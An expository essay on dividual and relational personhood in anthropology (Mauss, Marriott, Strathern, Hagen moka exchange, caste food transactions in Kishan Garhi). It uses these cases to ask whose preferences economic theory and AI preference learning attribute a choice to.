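# Dividual and relational personhood, and whose preferences count

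## Persons, preferences and the unit of choice

Relational personhood is the idea, developed mainly by anthropologists, that a person consists at least partly of ties to other people. Its best-known version is the dividual, a person conceived as divisible and composed of relations, substances or parts that come from others. The individual, by contrast, is conceived as an indivisible, bounded unit that exists before it enters into relations. Ethnographers built up this contrast from fieldwork in South Asia and in Melanesia, the region of the south-west Pacific that includes Papua New Guinea. The contrast matters outside anthropology because economists, and more recently the engineers who train AI systems on people's choices, have to attribute each choice to somebody, and they usually attribute it to an individual.

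A family may have to decide where a grandmother will live after a bad fall. She can go back to her flat, move in with her daughter, or enter a care home. A hospital social worker asks the grandmother, who wants to go back to her flat. Her son and daughter then discuss it and decide, since they will be paying. The decision will affect the grandmother, the daughter who would have to get up at night, and perhaps a grandchild who would lose a bedroom. So the questions of who is asked, who decides and whose welfare counts have different answers, and the family may find that normal.

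Alternatively, the grandmother might decide alone and give most weight to her daughter's sleep, or a legal guardian might ask everyone and count only the grandmother's good. The answer to each question could be one human being, several, or a group that people treat as one. These three questions are a working tool for comparing cases, and neither the anthropologists nor the economists discussed below divide the matter in quite this way. The third question can mean either whose welfare a family does count or whose it ought to count, and these may differ.

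### Organism, self and person

Whether the individual is a cultural assumption depends a good deal on what the word refers to. In 1989 the anthropologist Grace Harris proposed distinguishing three terms. *Circumcision and Psychogenesis* (de Wolf 1994) summarises her proposal. Harris used "individual" for a human being as a member of the human kind, "self" for one as the locus of experience, and "person" for one as an agent in society. She held that people everywhere think in all three ways, though the scope of each and the links between them differ widely. Because "individual" is also the opposite of "dividual", "organism" is a less ambiguous word for the first sense. In the family above, the organism has a broken hip, the self is frightened of losing her home, and the person is a tenant, a mother and a patient with a right to refuse treatment.

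The French sociologist Marcel Mauss gave a lecture in 1938 on the concept of the person. *The Category of the Person* (Carrithers, Collins and Lukes, 1985) printed a new English translation of it with a set of responses. Mauss put psychology aside at the start. He thought it plain that every human being had been aware of his own body and individuality. But he thought the concept of the person had a history, and he looked for that concept in the law and morality of different societies.

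Mauss's first case was the Zuni of the American Southwest, as the ethnographer Frank Hamilton Cushing had described them. Each clan had a limited stock of names, which corresponded to parts of its totem animal, such as the heart or the right foreleg. Each name carried a rank and a role in the clan's ceremonies. A clan was therefore something like a fixed set of roles, and when a man died a descendant could take over his name along with its title, rights and functions. Mauss called such a role a *personnage*. He argued that in ancient Rome the *persona* (the word for a mask) became the holder of general legal rights and duties, and that Christianity later added a conscience. Mauss thought the resulting idea of a person with both civic rights and a conscience, which modern Europeans take for granted, was very recent.

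The anthropologist Wendy James, in *Mauss and the Tortoise's Predicament*, a review of the 1985 volume, objects that Mauss ran law and morality together. She argues that a legal system can do without the modern notion of the person while the people living under it still treat one another as moral agents. A slave, for example, is a non-person under the law of the owners' society but may still write an autobiography. She also objects that Mauss's lecture never mentions power. Anyone who classes a foreigner or a woman as a non-person, or a whole clan or a pair of twins as a single person, is exercising power over somebody. N. J. Allen had already noted in the 1985 volume that some clan members might hold no role because they were female, too young or too old, or because there were not enough names to go round.

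James's objection seems right, and it limits what one can infer from a society's official category of the person. If the person in law is a clan, that partly settles who may decide, but it leaves open whether clan members have wishes of their own that somebody could ask about, and whether their welfare counts individually. Godfrey Lienhardt, another contributor to the volume, quotes a West African tale in which a king gives the dancing prize to the tortoise because the tortoise's dance goes on entirely inside him. People who tell that story have an idea of a private self, however their law defines a person.

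### How anthropologists came to speak of dividuals

"Individual" once meant "inseparable", nearly the reverse of what it means now. Bialecki and Daswani (2015), in *What is an individual?*, cite the critic Raymond Williams, who finds this older sense in medieval arguments about the Trinity. To describe an individual was to give an example of the group he belonged to. On Williams's account, writers began to speak of the individual in his own right only around 1600, and the Reformation and early capitalism then reinforced this usage.

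"Dividual" is an old English word (Milton used it in 1644), but McKim Marriott, an American anthropologist of India, brought it into anthropology. In a 1976 essay, he claimed that South Asians think of persons as divisible, taking in and giving off bits of substance in their dealings with others, rather than as "indivisible, bounded units" (the blog post *kula bodies ii dividuals* reproduces the passage). According to *The Lateral Development of the “Dividual” in Anthropology* (Nakazora 2016), David Schneider had analysed American kinship in terms of two elements, substance and code (roughly, shared blood and rules of conduct), and Marriott fused the two for India. Roy Wagner meanwhile applied Schneider's model to Melanesia, where Marilyn Strathern extended Wagner's work and borrowed the word "dividual" from Marriott. In *The Gender of the Gift* (1988), she described the Melanesian person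 as a "social microcosm", a composite of the relationships that produce it.

Smith (2012), in *From dividual and individual selves to porous subjects*, starts this history earlier, with Louis Dumont's comparisons of Indian and Western subjects in the 1950s, and judges that by the end of the century criticism had left the distinction between dividuals and individuals with little explanatory power. Part of the problem was that the concept of the dividual had been applied so widely. Marshall Sahlins complained in 2011 that the dividual was "threatening to become a universal form of pre-modern subjectivity", as if everyone outside the modern West were one.

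Sorting people into Western individuals and non-Western dividuals describes the world poorly. Bialecki and Daswani discuss work by Magnus Course, who finds that the autonomous individual who enters social relations by his own will is as much a part of life among the Mapuche of Chile as anywhere in the West. Course does not attribute this to colonialism or Christianity. James likewise cites Mark Elvin on the radical individualism of the ancient Chinese thinker Yang Ju. Strathern wrote that Melanesians conceive of the person as an individual as much as a dividual.

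Schram argues in *A society divided* that Marriott and Strathern never meant to sort cultures into two types. He takes the dividual as a thought experiment about what social theory would look like if it began from a different idea of the person. Many anthropologists nonetheless read it as a factual claim about Hindus or Melanesians, and some of Marriott's sentences, including the one about South Asians, invite that reading. Schram's reading is easier to defend and more useful here, because it lets us check case by case whether the people involved treat a particular act as coming from a bounded person or from a relation between persons.

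### What economists mean by a preference

In everyday speech a preference is a liking. Economists mean something thinner and more exact, a ranking of options. Start with a set of options, and write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y". The ranking has to meet two conditions:

- It is complete: for any two options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both (in which case the two are tied).
- It is transitive: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

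A utility function u represents the ranking if it gives every option a number such that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. For a finite list of options the two conditions guarantee that such a function exists, and it is easy to build: give each option the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If the grandmother ranks her flat above her daughter's house and the house above the care home, the flat gets 3, the house 2 and the home 1. (Where the options form a continuum, economists add a further condition, usually continuity.)

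The numbers represent only the order of her preferences. Scores of 100, 2 and 1 would represent the same ranking equally well, so one cannot infer from them that the flat would make her much happier, or compare her gain with her daughter's loss. Her ranking also need not match what is good for her. If she puts the care home first to spare her daughter, it gets the top score even though she may be loneliest there. Inferring a person's welfare from a ranking requires the further assumption that the person ranks the options by how well off he or she would be under each.

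Economists allow many kinds of options in a preference ranking. Barten and Bohm (2014), in *Consumer Theory*, survey versions of the theory in which commodities differ by date over an endless future, by the uncertain events they depend on, or by fine grades of quality, and note that many of the usual results about consumers still hold. Economists have often said less about who holds the ranking. The epigraph of HET Website's *The Consumer*, an essay on the history of the theory, is a 1906 remark by Vilfredo Pareto: "The individual can disappear, provided he leaves us [a] photograph of his tastes." In other words, an economist who has the ranking no longer needs the person. But nothing in the mathematics shows that the ranking came from one person. The relation ≽ must belong to somebody or something, which can be a firm, a clan or a couple, provided that its ranking is complete and transitive.

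That proviso has teeth. Suppose the family votes on the options two at a time.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | Flat | Daughter's house | Care home |
| Daughter, who fears another fall | Daughter's house | Care home | Flat |
| Son, who worries about his sister | Care home | Flat | Daughter's house |

A family of three votes two to one for the flat over the daughter's house, for the house over the care home, and for the care home over the flat. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, which no utility function can represent. Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. If the family let the daughter decide everything, "the family's preference" would be complete and transitive, because it would be hers. So whether a group has a preference in the economist's sense depends on how the group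 decides. Strictly, one cannot assume that a single person has such a preference either, since people sometimes choose in cycles too.

Economists seldom observe a ranking directly. They infer it from choices, and at this step they usually assume that it belongs to an individual. An observer who knows only that the grandmother moved to her daughter's house may record that she preferred it to her flat. In this family that would be false, because the observer has attributed the choice to the wrong bearer. The mistake has nothing to do with completeness or transitivity.

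### Explaining by individuals and counting individuals

In this area, "individualism" can mean either of two doctrines, which people often confuse. Methodological individualism is a rule for explaining social events by what individuals want, believe and do. The economist Joseph Schumpeter coined the phrase in German in 1908, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*. Normative individualism is the claim that only the interests of individuals ultimately matter. Schumpeter insisted that his methodological rule did not commit anyone to a political position.

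One can be an individualist about explanation without being an individualist about what matters, or the reverse. An economist might explain a clan's gifts entirely by its members' wish for prestige and fear of their rivals, and also believe that the clan's survival is worth something beyond the good it does any member. Her colleague might think that the clan's marriages follow from kinship rules that no list of private motives could explain, and still judge each marriage by how the bride and groom fare.

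The difference affects what ethnography can prove. Evidence that people act as parts of a lineage counts against some individualist explanations, but the claim that the lineage's interests should outweigh those of a woman who belongs to it needs a separate argument. Likewise, the fact that each woman's welfare counts is not evidence that she made the choice or that anyone asked her.

### Learning preferences from choices

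Preference learning methods fit a model to people's choices or comparisons so that a system can act on predictions of what they prefer. Engineers collect records of, for instance, which of two films someone picked or which of two chatbot answers someone judged better. They then adjust the model so that, as often as possible, it scores the chosen option higher. The model can then score options that nobody has compared, and the engineers can use the scores to decide what a system recommends or to train another system to produce answers that score well. Preference learning takes from economics both the idea of a preference and the problem of identifying its bearer. A record typically comes with an account or a worker's number attached, so it is natural to assume that it reflects the wants of one bounded person. Suppose the son opens a care-planning app under the grandmother's account and taps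 "daughter's house". A model fitted to that record may well predict the next choice made from the account but be wrong about what the grandmother wants.

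## Pigs and ceremonial exchange in Mount Hagen

When a man in Mount Hagen hands a pig to another man, it is hard to say whose act the gift is, because the giver's wife probably did much of the work of raising the pig and the recipient may have pressed for it. Mount Hagen is in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, and its people, whom anthropologists call Hageners, speak Melpa. Marilyn Strathern did fieldwork there in the 1960s, and her book *The Gender of the Gift* discusses the rest of Melanesia from the perspective of Hagen.

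The pig goes into moka, a competitive ceremonial exchange in which men give one another pigs and valuable shells. In his introduction to the 2022 reissue of Strathern's *Property, Substance and Effect* (1999), Eric Hirsch explains that competitive exchange between clans grew under colonial rule, when the government suppressed clan warfare and Australians brought in large quantities of pearl shells to trade with Hagen men. Money later replaced the shells. This section describes moka roughly as Strathern first saw it.

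### From the house to the ceremonial ground

Strathern's *L'accomplissement du sexe* (2022), a French translation of a 1978 essay, describes how Hagen spouses divide the work of raising pigs. A husband often brings a pig into the household through his exchanges, and his wife then looks after it and raises its young. Women do most of the gardening and pig-rearing, although men also garden and clear land for planting. A grown pig is therefore the work of both spouses, and Hageners acknowledge this. Strathern calls such joint work multiple authorship, meaning that both spouses produced the pig and neither made a separate part of it.

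Men preparing a moka gift keep its size secret. Andrew Strathern and Pamela Stewart (1998) report in *The Embodiment of Responsibility* that Hageners compare the gift at this stage to a snake at the edge of the undergrowth, with its head showing and the length of its body hidden. On the day of the exchange, dancers who have decorated themselves separately come together and display themselves on the ceremonial ground. The husband gives the pig to his exchange partner, also a man. The partner then owes him a return gift, which should be larger, and so one exchange leads to another.

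The husband gains a name by influencing people, above all exchange partners and fellow clansmen. Hard work in the garden would not have earned him one, since "Anyone can make gardens if he applies himself" (Strathern 1972, quoted by Hirsch). The men who are best at influencing others become "big men", leaders who depend on influence.

Most of Strathern's vocabulary describes what happens to the pig, and to the man, between the house and the ceremonial ground. At home the pig belongs to a cross-sex relation, one between a man and a woman. In moka it passes through a same-sex relation, here one between two men. (Neither term refers to sexual orientation.) The change of relation also changes what the man is. In relation to his wife he is several, because what he produces he produces with her. In front of other men he appears as a single male person. Margaret Jolly (1992), in *Partible Persons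 and Multiple Authors*, draws out a further difference. A husband and wife affect each other directly, without giving each other parts of themselves, whereas two exchange partners need something to pass between them. Hageners see wealth as lying on a man's skin, where he can attach it and take it off again. The pig is in this sense a detachable part of the man who gives it, and a person with such parts is a partible person. (Cecilia Busby later contrasted this with ideas of the person in India.)

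A Hagen dancer illustrates Strathern's phrase "social microcosm". According to Hirsch, the feathers, shells and paint on the dancer are parts of the people whose support made his performance possible. They show that he is made of his relations with those people, and also that he has separated himself from them, as he must in order to perform. The man with the pig is in the same position. His marriage and his wife's work are part of him, but to give the pig as one man facing another, he has to put the marriage in the background temporarily.

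Strathern calls this an eclipse. In a lunar eclipse, she writes, "there can only be partial concealment not obliteration". The people watching know how pigs are raised, and the gift would lose its effect if they forgot. The husband eclipses his own work at home as well as his wife's. On the ceremonial ground, he turns the household's work into wealth and his own reputation.

Roy Wagner, the anthropologist to whom Strathern owes most on this subject, took the idea further with the "fractal person", named after shapes that look alike at every magnification. Such a person can exist at any scale, as a yam, a human being or a clan ancestor. A big man can stand for his whole group, and the group can give and owe as a man does. Wagner would think it a mistake to ask whether the real unit is the man or the clan. An economist would still have to ask, because a clan that gives pigs as a single body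 may have no consistent ranking of what to do with them, like the family that voted in a cycle over the grandmother's future.

### Acting with another in mind

In her reply to critics, Strathern (1992) repeats the book's definition of an agent as someone who behaves "with another in mind". She distinguishes agents from persons. A person is made of many relations, and becomes an agent by acting in one of them. In moka, the husband gives the pig because of his exchange partner, and the gift takes effect in the partner, who is now in debt. So the cause of the act and its result may both lie in someone other than the agent. The act is still the husband's own. Strathern writes that an agent always acts "for oneself", and that he puts others in a definite relation to him only by doing so.

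An economist could reply that this definition leaves private preferences intact, because a utility function can depend on anything, including other people's happiness, their good opinion and what one owes them. If the husband gives the pig because he cares what his partner thinks, the economist adds the partner's opinion to the husband's utility function.

The difficulty arises when the husband's ranking of the same options changes with the setting. Suppose he can give the pig to his exchange partner, give it to his wife's brother, or keep it. (The rankings here are invented.) On the ceremonial ground, facing his partner, he ranks the partner first, the brother second and keeping the pig last. At home with his wife, he ranks the brother first, the partner second and keeping the pig last. An observer who pooled his choices from the two settings would conclude that he prefers the partner to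 the brother and the brother to the partner, and is confused.

One can repair this by describing the options more fully, so that "give the pig to the partner, in front of the partner" and "give the pig to the partner, as agreed at home with my wife" become different options. The man may well have a complete and transitive ranking of this longer list. But an observer then cannot use his choices on the ceremonial ground to infer what he would choose at home without a further assumption connecting the two. Strathern's definition is therefore compatible with the mathematics of preference, but it casts doubt on the assumption that a man has one ranking, formed in private, which he carries unchanged from one relation to the next.

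### Noman, and anger that makes people ill

In March 1992 *Pacific Studies* printed three reviews of *The Gender of the Gift* and Strathern's reply. In one of them, *On Melanesianism*, Paula Brown (1992) asked, "Where is volition?" The people in the book seemed to her to perform fixed roles, as husband, kinsman or partner, rather than to choose or invent.

This is a fair criticism of how the book reads, but it would be badly wrong as a description of Hageners, who talk a great deal about what goes on in people's minds. The Melpa word is *noman*, which translators usually render as "mind" or "will". Andrew Strathern and Stewart describe it as the mortal mind, distinct from the *min*, the soul that survives death. The noman is where a person feels *popokl*, the anger or frustration that comes from being wronged. To settle a conflict, people have to remove the anger and bring the minds of those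 involved into line, which would be unnecessary if their minds did not differ.

Hageners expect a person who hides popokl to fall ill. In the older way of thinking, the illness was a legitimate protest. People considered it right, and even necessary, to declare one's anger to get redress, and undeclared anger would show in the body instead. Melpa speakers use the same expression for an illness coming to the surface as for a star that shines when no cloud covers it. A wife who resented the loss of a pig would thus have had a recognised way to make that known, even if nobody had asked her beforehand, but it would have worked only after the event and with some harm to her health.

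Christianity has since changed how people understand such an illness. Members of the newer charismatic churches treat the anger itself as a sin and urge the sick person to cast it out and forgive. People once took the illness as a sign that others had done wrong, but now they hold it at least partly against the sick person.

A dispute from the 1980s shows how far Hageners go in treating an adult's mind as his own. A man called K. found another man's pig in a garden and tethered it. The pig then vanished, and its owner said that its footprints led towards K.'s house. The men hearing the case established when K. had left a card game that evening. They were sarcastic with him, appealed to peace among neighbours and suggested that his kin would gladly help to pay. One of his relatives told him that he was not a small boy whom they could force to tell the truth. K. admitted only to tethering the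 pig and offered to go to an outside court. The men eventually dropped the matter, and the pig turned up. K.'s kin were ready to share the payment, as one would expect of people made of relations, but nobody thought that they could confess for him.

Hageners speak freely about what the other sex wants. In the 1978 essay, Strathern reports that men accuse women of limitless desires, such as wanting a husband's sexual attention all to themselves. Women in turn say that the men's cults are an excuse to eat pork without sharing it. Each sex evidently thinks the other has a will, and an excessive one. The inequality lies in how people rate those wills. Hagen ideas about gender include weakness of mind, and people say that only men can be important, although they readily add that some women are "like men" in this respect. A dividual in Hagen therefore has wants, grudges and the capacity to refuse,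 and a model of such a person without a will would be inaccurate.

### Does the husband take his wife's work?

When a couple produce a pig together but only the husband gains a name from it, he may seem to have taken something from his wife. Lisette Josephides, whose 1983 article on the subject concerned the Kewa, another Highlands people, argued that he has. In Jolly's summary, Josephides holds that when married couples speak of "looking after" each other, this talk of reciprocity masks a hierarchy. As the pig passes from man to man, it gains value as wealth and the men gain prestige. Attention shifts to the exchange, which Josephides calls a "smokescreen" for the pig's real origin in work at home.

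In the book, Strathern replied by asking how people can conceal what they do not know themselves. She also argued that the charge of appropriation depends on the Western idea that people naturally own what they do and make. Marx's theory of surplus value also depends on it, since an employer can take the value of a worker's labour only if the labour was the worker's to begin with. If Hageners see the pig as a joint product from the outset, no part of it was ever the wife's alone for the husband to take. He does not deny her work either, since eclipsing it leaves it partly visible.

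The question about concealment is the weaker reply, because an idea can serve men's interests without any man having planned it that way. Roger Keesing (1992), another of the reviewers in *Pacific Studies*, likewise says that one need not imagine men sitting in the men's house devising cosmologies to keep women at work. He adds that women may have helped to make the ideas and that the result can still favour men.

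The argument about property has more force. It defeats the claim that the husband has stolen from his wife. But one can object to the arrangement without any theory of ownership, by comparing how much each spouse does with how much each gets. Keesing proposes to measure the energy that men and women expend over time, which he thinks would be more informative than asking local ideologues, whether in New Guinea or in England. He accepts Strathern's point that the imbalance of labour is often smaller than talk of exploitation suggests, though he thinks it has probably grown since steel tools arrived. (Presumably they saved men more work than women.)

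Hageners may also have come to accept the idea of property within a marriage. In 1997 a woman told Andrew Strathern and Stewart that her husband had wrecked her house in a drunken rage because, he said, she had stolen some of his coffee beans. He would not build her another because of the popokl between them. His accusation implies that he did not regard everything the couple produced as joint, though this is only one marriage, and coffee, unlike a moka pig, is a cash crop.

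Jolly accepts nearly all of Strathern's account but still disagrees with her. Even if husband and wife are both the pig's authors, and everyone says so, their authorship may be unequal. On South Pentecost in Vanuatu, where Jolly did fieldwork, people acknowledge that women's labour goes into yams and pigs. But when men exchange these goods, they present them as male, and women's work counts for less. Jolly uses the term "encompassment" for this way of recognising women's work while ranking it below men's. A man also obscures his domestic side when he goes out to exchange, but he then has a role on the ceremonial ground as a giver. A woman who does not take part in the exchange has no such second role, so she loses more when her domestic side is obscured.

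Jolly's argument concerns Vanuatu, but Strathern's Hagen material supports it. Strathern's 1978 essay reports that Hageners rank exchange above gardening, though they admit that gardening is necessary, and that they consider women's tasks less important than men's. In her foreword to Pascale Bonnemère's *Acting for Others* (2018), a study of a different people of Papua New Guinea, she observed that women's participation in men's rites does not imply symmetry, which is close to Jolly's point. On this evidence, a pig's multiple authorship does not show whether its makers benefited equally from it.

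### The men at his back

Jolly also took Strathern to be denying that men in the Highlands dominate women. Strathern was puzzled and quoted to her reviewers several pages of the book in which men demand obedience from women, override their concerns and beat them. She had written that men and women act with equal assertion, but that a man in a quarrel often has other men's support. He sees his own acts repeated by men like himself, and this makes him larger than he would be alone. A big man needs "small" women and children to show his size.

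She wrote that individual men in Hagen override the particular interests of others "by reference to categorical, collective imperatives", and that women there have no such recourse. If the wife wants the pig to go to her brother and the husband wants to give it to a rival who has been boasting, he can say that the clan's name is at stake, while she can say only that she would like her brother to have it. His wish may be just as personal as hers, but people will hear it as the clan's.

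This affects both who decides and any attempt to learn what a clan prefers. An outsider who asked about the clan's preferences would probably be told what certain men wanted, which those men would sincerely describe as what the clan required. This can happen even though persons in Hagen are made of relations. Being made of relations may even make it more likely, because a man who can truthfully say that his clan is part of him will find it easy to speak in its name.

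The quoted passages show that Strathern did not deny male domination. She denied that each act of domination stands for a larger structure in which men represent society and women represent nature. But she also wrote that every act could be described as an act of domination, since every agent imposes on somebody. Jolly could reasonably object that this obscures the difference between giving a man a pig and beating one's wife. Domination that is partial, and that women help to create, is still domination. Strathern partly conceded the point, allowing that her view was perhaps "too anarchic".

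She thought English was part of the trouble. If she wrote that men's exchanges served their wives' domestic concerns, readers would think the men had appropriated those concerns, and if she wrote that women's domestic work served their husbands' exchanges, readers would think the women were subservient. She knew of no wording that avoided both readings. This is a real problem for anyone describing a marriage in which each spouse works with the other in mind, but it doesn't address the question of which spouse gets hit.

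### A deliberate caricature

Strathern contrasts a "gift economy", in which people exchange things to make relations, with a "commodity economy", in which they want the things themselves. She assigns gifts to Melanesia and commodities to the West. Keesing reread her book in a Kwaio settlement in the mountains of Malaita, in Solomon Islands, where his friends were buying and selling areca nuts, woven bags and taro crops for strings of shell beads. Much of social life in Canberra, meanwhile, seemed to him to fit the supposedly Melanesian pattern. He concluded that people everywhere move between gift and commodity thinking "a dozen times a day", and that Strathern had polarised the two almost to the point of caricature. He also doubted that "Melanesia" named anything real, since the Kwaio language is related to Samoan but not to the languages of mainland New Guinea.

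Brown offers a small counter-example from the Chimbu, another Highlands people. After a pig feast, the Chimbu trade plumes and other valuables for young pigs to rebuild their herds, and they often name a pig after whatever they traded for it. A pig named Money is hard to reconcile with a theory in which everything is a gift. Jolly questions the Western side of the contrast. She asks whether Westerners never see people as composites of relations, or never recognise that one person's act may have been drawn out by another. (Later anthropologists developed this into the claim that everyone is both dividual and individual.) Jolly adds that the contrast leaves out history, since Europeans and Melanesians have long influenced each other and produced ways of life that are neither purely one nor the other.

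Strathern accepted most of the points about history and conceded more about the gift economy than one might expect. She said the term had perhaps sounded too concrete. She had meant it as a shorthand, even a caricature, and "precisely, a rhetorical exercise", not as a type of economy with pure or mixed examples. She wanted to show how far anthropologists had relied on ideas about property and individuals when they described the Highlands, and she needed a contrasting language to make those ideas stand out. She used "Melanesia" to mean a range of related material extending outwards from Hagen, without natural boundaries. She drew her picture of the West largely from the writings of anthropologists, and insisted that the logic of commodities existed in those writings "if nowhere else".

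Her defence, that the contrast is a deliberate fiction, answers the charge of misdescribing Melanesia, even if things are more mixed in reality. The fiction has also been useful, because without it those arguing about who owns the pig might never have got past the assumption that somebody must own it. But if the contrast is a fiction, one cannot also cite it as a finding about how Melanesians think. This is easy to forget, and some admirers of the book do. Hirsch, for instance, stresses that the contrast exists for purposes of description, yet in the same introduction he tells readers that Melanesians take relations as given while Euro-Americans take individuality for granted.

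Strathern had tried to prevent this misreading of *The Gender of the Gift*. In a passage that Brown quotes, she says that she has presented an analysis of what Melanesian ideas might look like if they took the form of Western anthropological and feminist concerns, not the ideas themselves. Such an analysis cannot establish what Melanesians want, so the book cannot support the claim that they lack individual preferences, or that a Hagen wife wants whatever raises her husband's name.

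The ethnographic observations in the same body of work are ordinary factual claims that other fieldworkers can check. Women do most of the pig-rearing, men give the pigs away in moka, and the name goes to the man. These observations establish that a record of the gift under the husband's name is poor evidence of what his wife wanted, but they do not show what she did want.

That requires evidence about her in particular, which is hard to find. How people act when they get new options provides some evidence. Keesing notes that young men among the Sambia, a people with severe initiation rites, left in large numbers for Port Moresby once they had the choice. In Hagen, cash crops gave women money of their own on a scale not possible before, and Andrew Strathern and Stewart report that these earnings "flowed readily" into compensation payments, the wealth that groups hand over for deaths and injuries.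 The women may have wanted what the men wanted, or they may have found the men hard to refuse, and the payments alone don't show which.

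## Food, gifts and the Hindu person

In Mount Hagen a man gains prestige by giving pigs away, and he expects a larger gift back. In the north Indian village that McKim Marriott called Kishan Garhi, giving also raised the rank of the giver and his whole caste, but only if the other side gave nothing in return. A caste is a hereditary group whose members marry among themselves and which its neighbours rank above or below others. Marriott lived in the village for fourteen months in the early 1950s. Its 166 families belonged to twenty-four castes, from Brahmans, the priestly caste, down to Sweepers, who cleared away other people's refuse and excrement.

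### Reading rank from meals

High-caste villagers told Marriott that low castes did dirty work and ate dirty things, so he first tried to build an index of diet and occupation that would predict rank. He recounts in *Structure and Change in Indian Society* (1968) that he failed. The Muslim castes ate meat openly but ranked above the Washermen and Leatherworkers, who said they ate none. Nobody could explain from their trades why Carpenters ranked above Gardeners. Marriott himself openly liked meat and eggs, yet he ranked near the top, insofar as he had a caste rank at all.

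When villagers had trouble ranking a caste, though, they talked about who took food from whom. One man said that Barbers were lower than Watermen because a Barber accepts ordinary bread from the Waterman's house after shaving him. Such remarks followed the rule that whoever gives food ranks above whoever accepts it, and that two who accept each other's food are equal.

An example with three castes shows how a ranking follows from this rule. Suppose B and C accept A's food, only C accepts B's, and nobody accepts C's. In the table, a 1 means that the column's caste accepts food from the row's caste.

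| Giver | A accepts | B accepts | C accepts | Foods given | Foods received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| B | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 2 | −2 |

If we subtract the foods each caste receives from the foods it gives, we can rank A first, B second and C last without asking anyone which caste is higher.

Marriott drew up such a table for each of five things that passed between castes: raw ingredients, *pakka* food (feast dishes cooked with ghee), *kacca* food (the plain barley bread that families ate daily and gave to servants as pay), leavings on used plates, and excrement. For the last two, "receiving" meant taking them away. He then added up the three tables that best distinguished the castes (pakka food, kacca food and leavings). With three tables and twenty-three other castes, a caste's score could run from +69 to −69. The Brahmans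 scored +57 and the Sweepers −66.

He had also asked twenty-four men to rank the castes by sorting cards, and 93 per cent of their opinions about pairs of castes agreed. The cards yielded thirteen ranks and the meals twelve. Nine ranks were the same in both orders, and no pair of castes was ranked in opposite ways.

The two rankings match impressively well, but they are not fully independent. Marriott saw transactions for about 30 per cent of the cells in his tables and heard about particular cases for another 25 per cent. He filled in the rest, nearly half, from what villagers said would normally happen. For those cells, he was comparing the villagers' beliefs about rank with their beliefs about who would eat whose food.

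The card-sorters were also all men, and each tried to rank the castes as he thought most people would. Joseph Elder, who surveyed another village in the same state, reports in the same volume that he had been missing women, especially new brides, until a random sample forced him to talk to them. Within a family in Kishan Garhi, a wife typically dealt with the leavings, which marked her as lower than the man who had eaten, but a table of castes does not show rank within families.

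### Turning down the bread

If B stops accepting A's food while C still accepts food from both, A and B have each given one food and received none. B's refusal therefore makes their scores equal, at +1 each.

The Goatherds of Kishan Garhi rose partly in this way. They had grown rich in the 1930s after buying some of the best land in the village cheaply from an insolvent landlord. They had accepted kacca bread from higher castes in return for services at weddings and at the harvest, until one large Goatherd family persuaded the others to stop. The Goatherds also hired Barbers and Watermen at high rates and eventually got them to accept their kacca bread. When their own Brahman priest would not eat at their feasts, they replaced him with one from a neighbouring village. Later they attached a secret condition to a generous loan, and some poor Brahmans from the village's oldest Brahman lineage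 came to dine, which nearly split the village's Brahmans.

Refusal works only against someone who cannot refuse in return. When the Carpenters once stopped taking feast food from the Brahmans, the Brahmans stopped taking it from them, and neither side gained. But the Carpenters gained two points by refusing the Brahmans' kacca bread and dirty plates, because the Brahmans had never accepted either from them and so had nothing to refuse in return.

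One can infer very little about whether a Goatherd liked barley or was hungry from his refusal of a barley loaf. A caste's rank belonged jointly to all its members, so anyone who accepted the loaf might lower the rank of the others, and one family had persuaded the rest to refuse. The Brahmans who came to dinner ate under the terms of a loan, so one can infer just as little about their tastes. Recording these choices as private tastes would leave out most of the people who had a say in them and most of those whose standing was at stake.

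### Conduct in the body

Marriott treated food mainly as a token of rank in his 1968 chapter, but gave it a much larger role in "Hindu Transactions", the 1976 essay in which he called South Asians dividual. *McKim Marriott's Theory of "Coded Substance"* (Levitt 2011) reproduces the essay's central passages. Marriott argued that Westerners usually separate an action from the actor, and a rule of conduct from the body of the person who ought to follow it, but that most South Asians do not. For them code and substance "cannot have separate existences", so he wrote of "coded substance", bodily matter with a way of behaving built into it. *Kula Bodies*, the blog post that quotes his definition of the dividual, gives blood, alcohol, cooked food and knowledge as examples.

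Marriott and the historian Ronald Inden based part of this theory on research in Bengal by Inden and Ralph Nicholas, who studied Muslims as well as Hindus. Bengalis held that marriage changed a woman's body and, with it, her inborn code of conduct. Marriott and Inden wrote that South Asians more generally think people's moral qualities can change with what they eat, whom they sleep with and which ceremonies they take part in. Karen Leonard and Susan Weller explain how this view applies to caste. A person's dharma, or proper conduct, is thought to be encoded in physical substance that members of a subcaste share, so marrying among themselves protects their way of life as well as their bloodline.

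If Marriott is right, a person who ate someone else's food in Kishan Garhi took in something of the giver's nature, along with the conduct that goes with it. The eater would have become a slightly different person, perhaps with different wants. This is a problem for inferring preferences from choices, since the simplest versions of revealed preference theory assume that a person's ranking of options stays the same while he consumes what he chose. Economists do have models of habit and addiction in which consumption changes later tastes, so the problem is not insurmountable.

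Some of Marriott's own observations fit the theory badly. Brahmans in Kishan Garhi would not eat flour a Leatherworker woman had ground in her own house and sold to them, but they would eat flour she had ground as an employee in a Brahman house. In 1968, Marriott concluded that control of the work mattered and touch did not. If her substance passed into the flour through her hands, it should have done so in both houses. He could answer that control over the work is part of what passes with the food, because in his later theory an action and its actor are inseparable. But then it is hard to think of an observation that would count against him. The theory is also hard to test because, as Levitt presents it, South Asians take these transfers so much for granted that they never put them into words, and an outsider has to infer them from usage.

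### Four strategies

In the same essay, Marriott sorted groups by how much they give and how much they take. He matched his four strategies with the four *varnas*, the broad classes of classical Hindu thought. Actual castes fit into these classes only roughly.

| Strategy | Gives | Receives | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Much | Little | Brahmans (priests) |
| Maximal | Much | Much | Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors) |
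| Minimal | Little | Little | Vaishyas (merchants and producers) |
| Pessimal | Little | Much | Shudras (servants) |

A ruler feasts, fights, marries and employs people widely, so he takes in and gives out a great mixture of substances. A merchant of the minimal type keeps such exchanges few. A study of Jain worship on HereNow4U describes the extreme case of the minimal strategy. The Jains, an Indian religious community, worship teachers who have left the world entirely. Such a teacher can neither receive an offering nor give anything back, and according to the study he is the perfect embodiment of what Marriott termed "symmetrical nonexchange".

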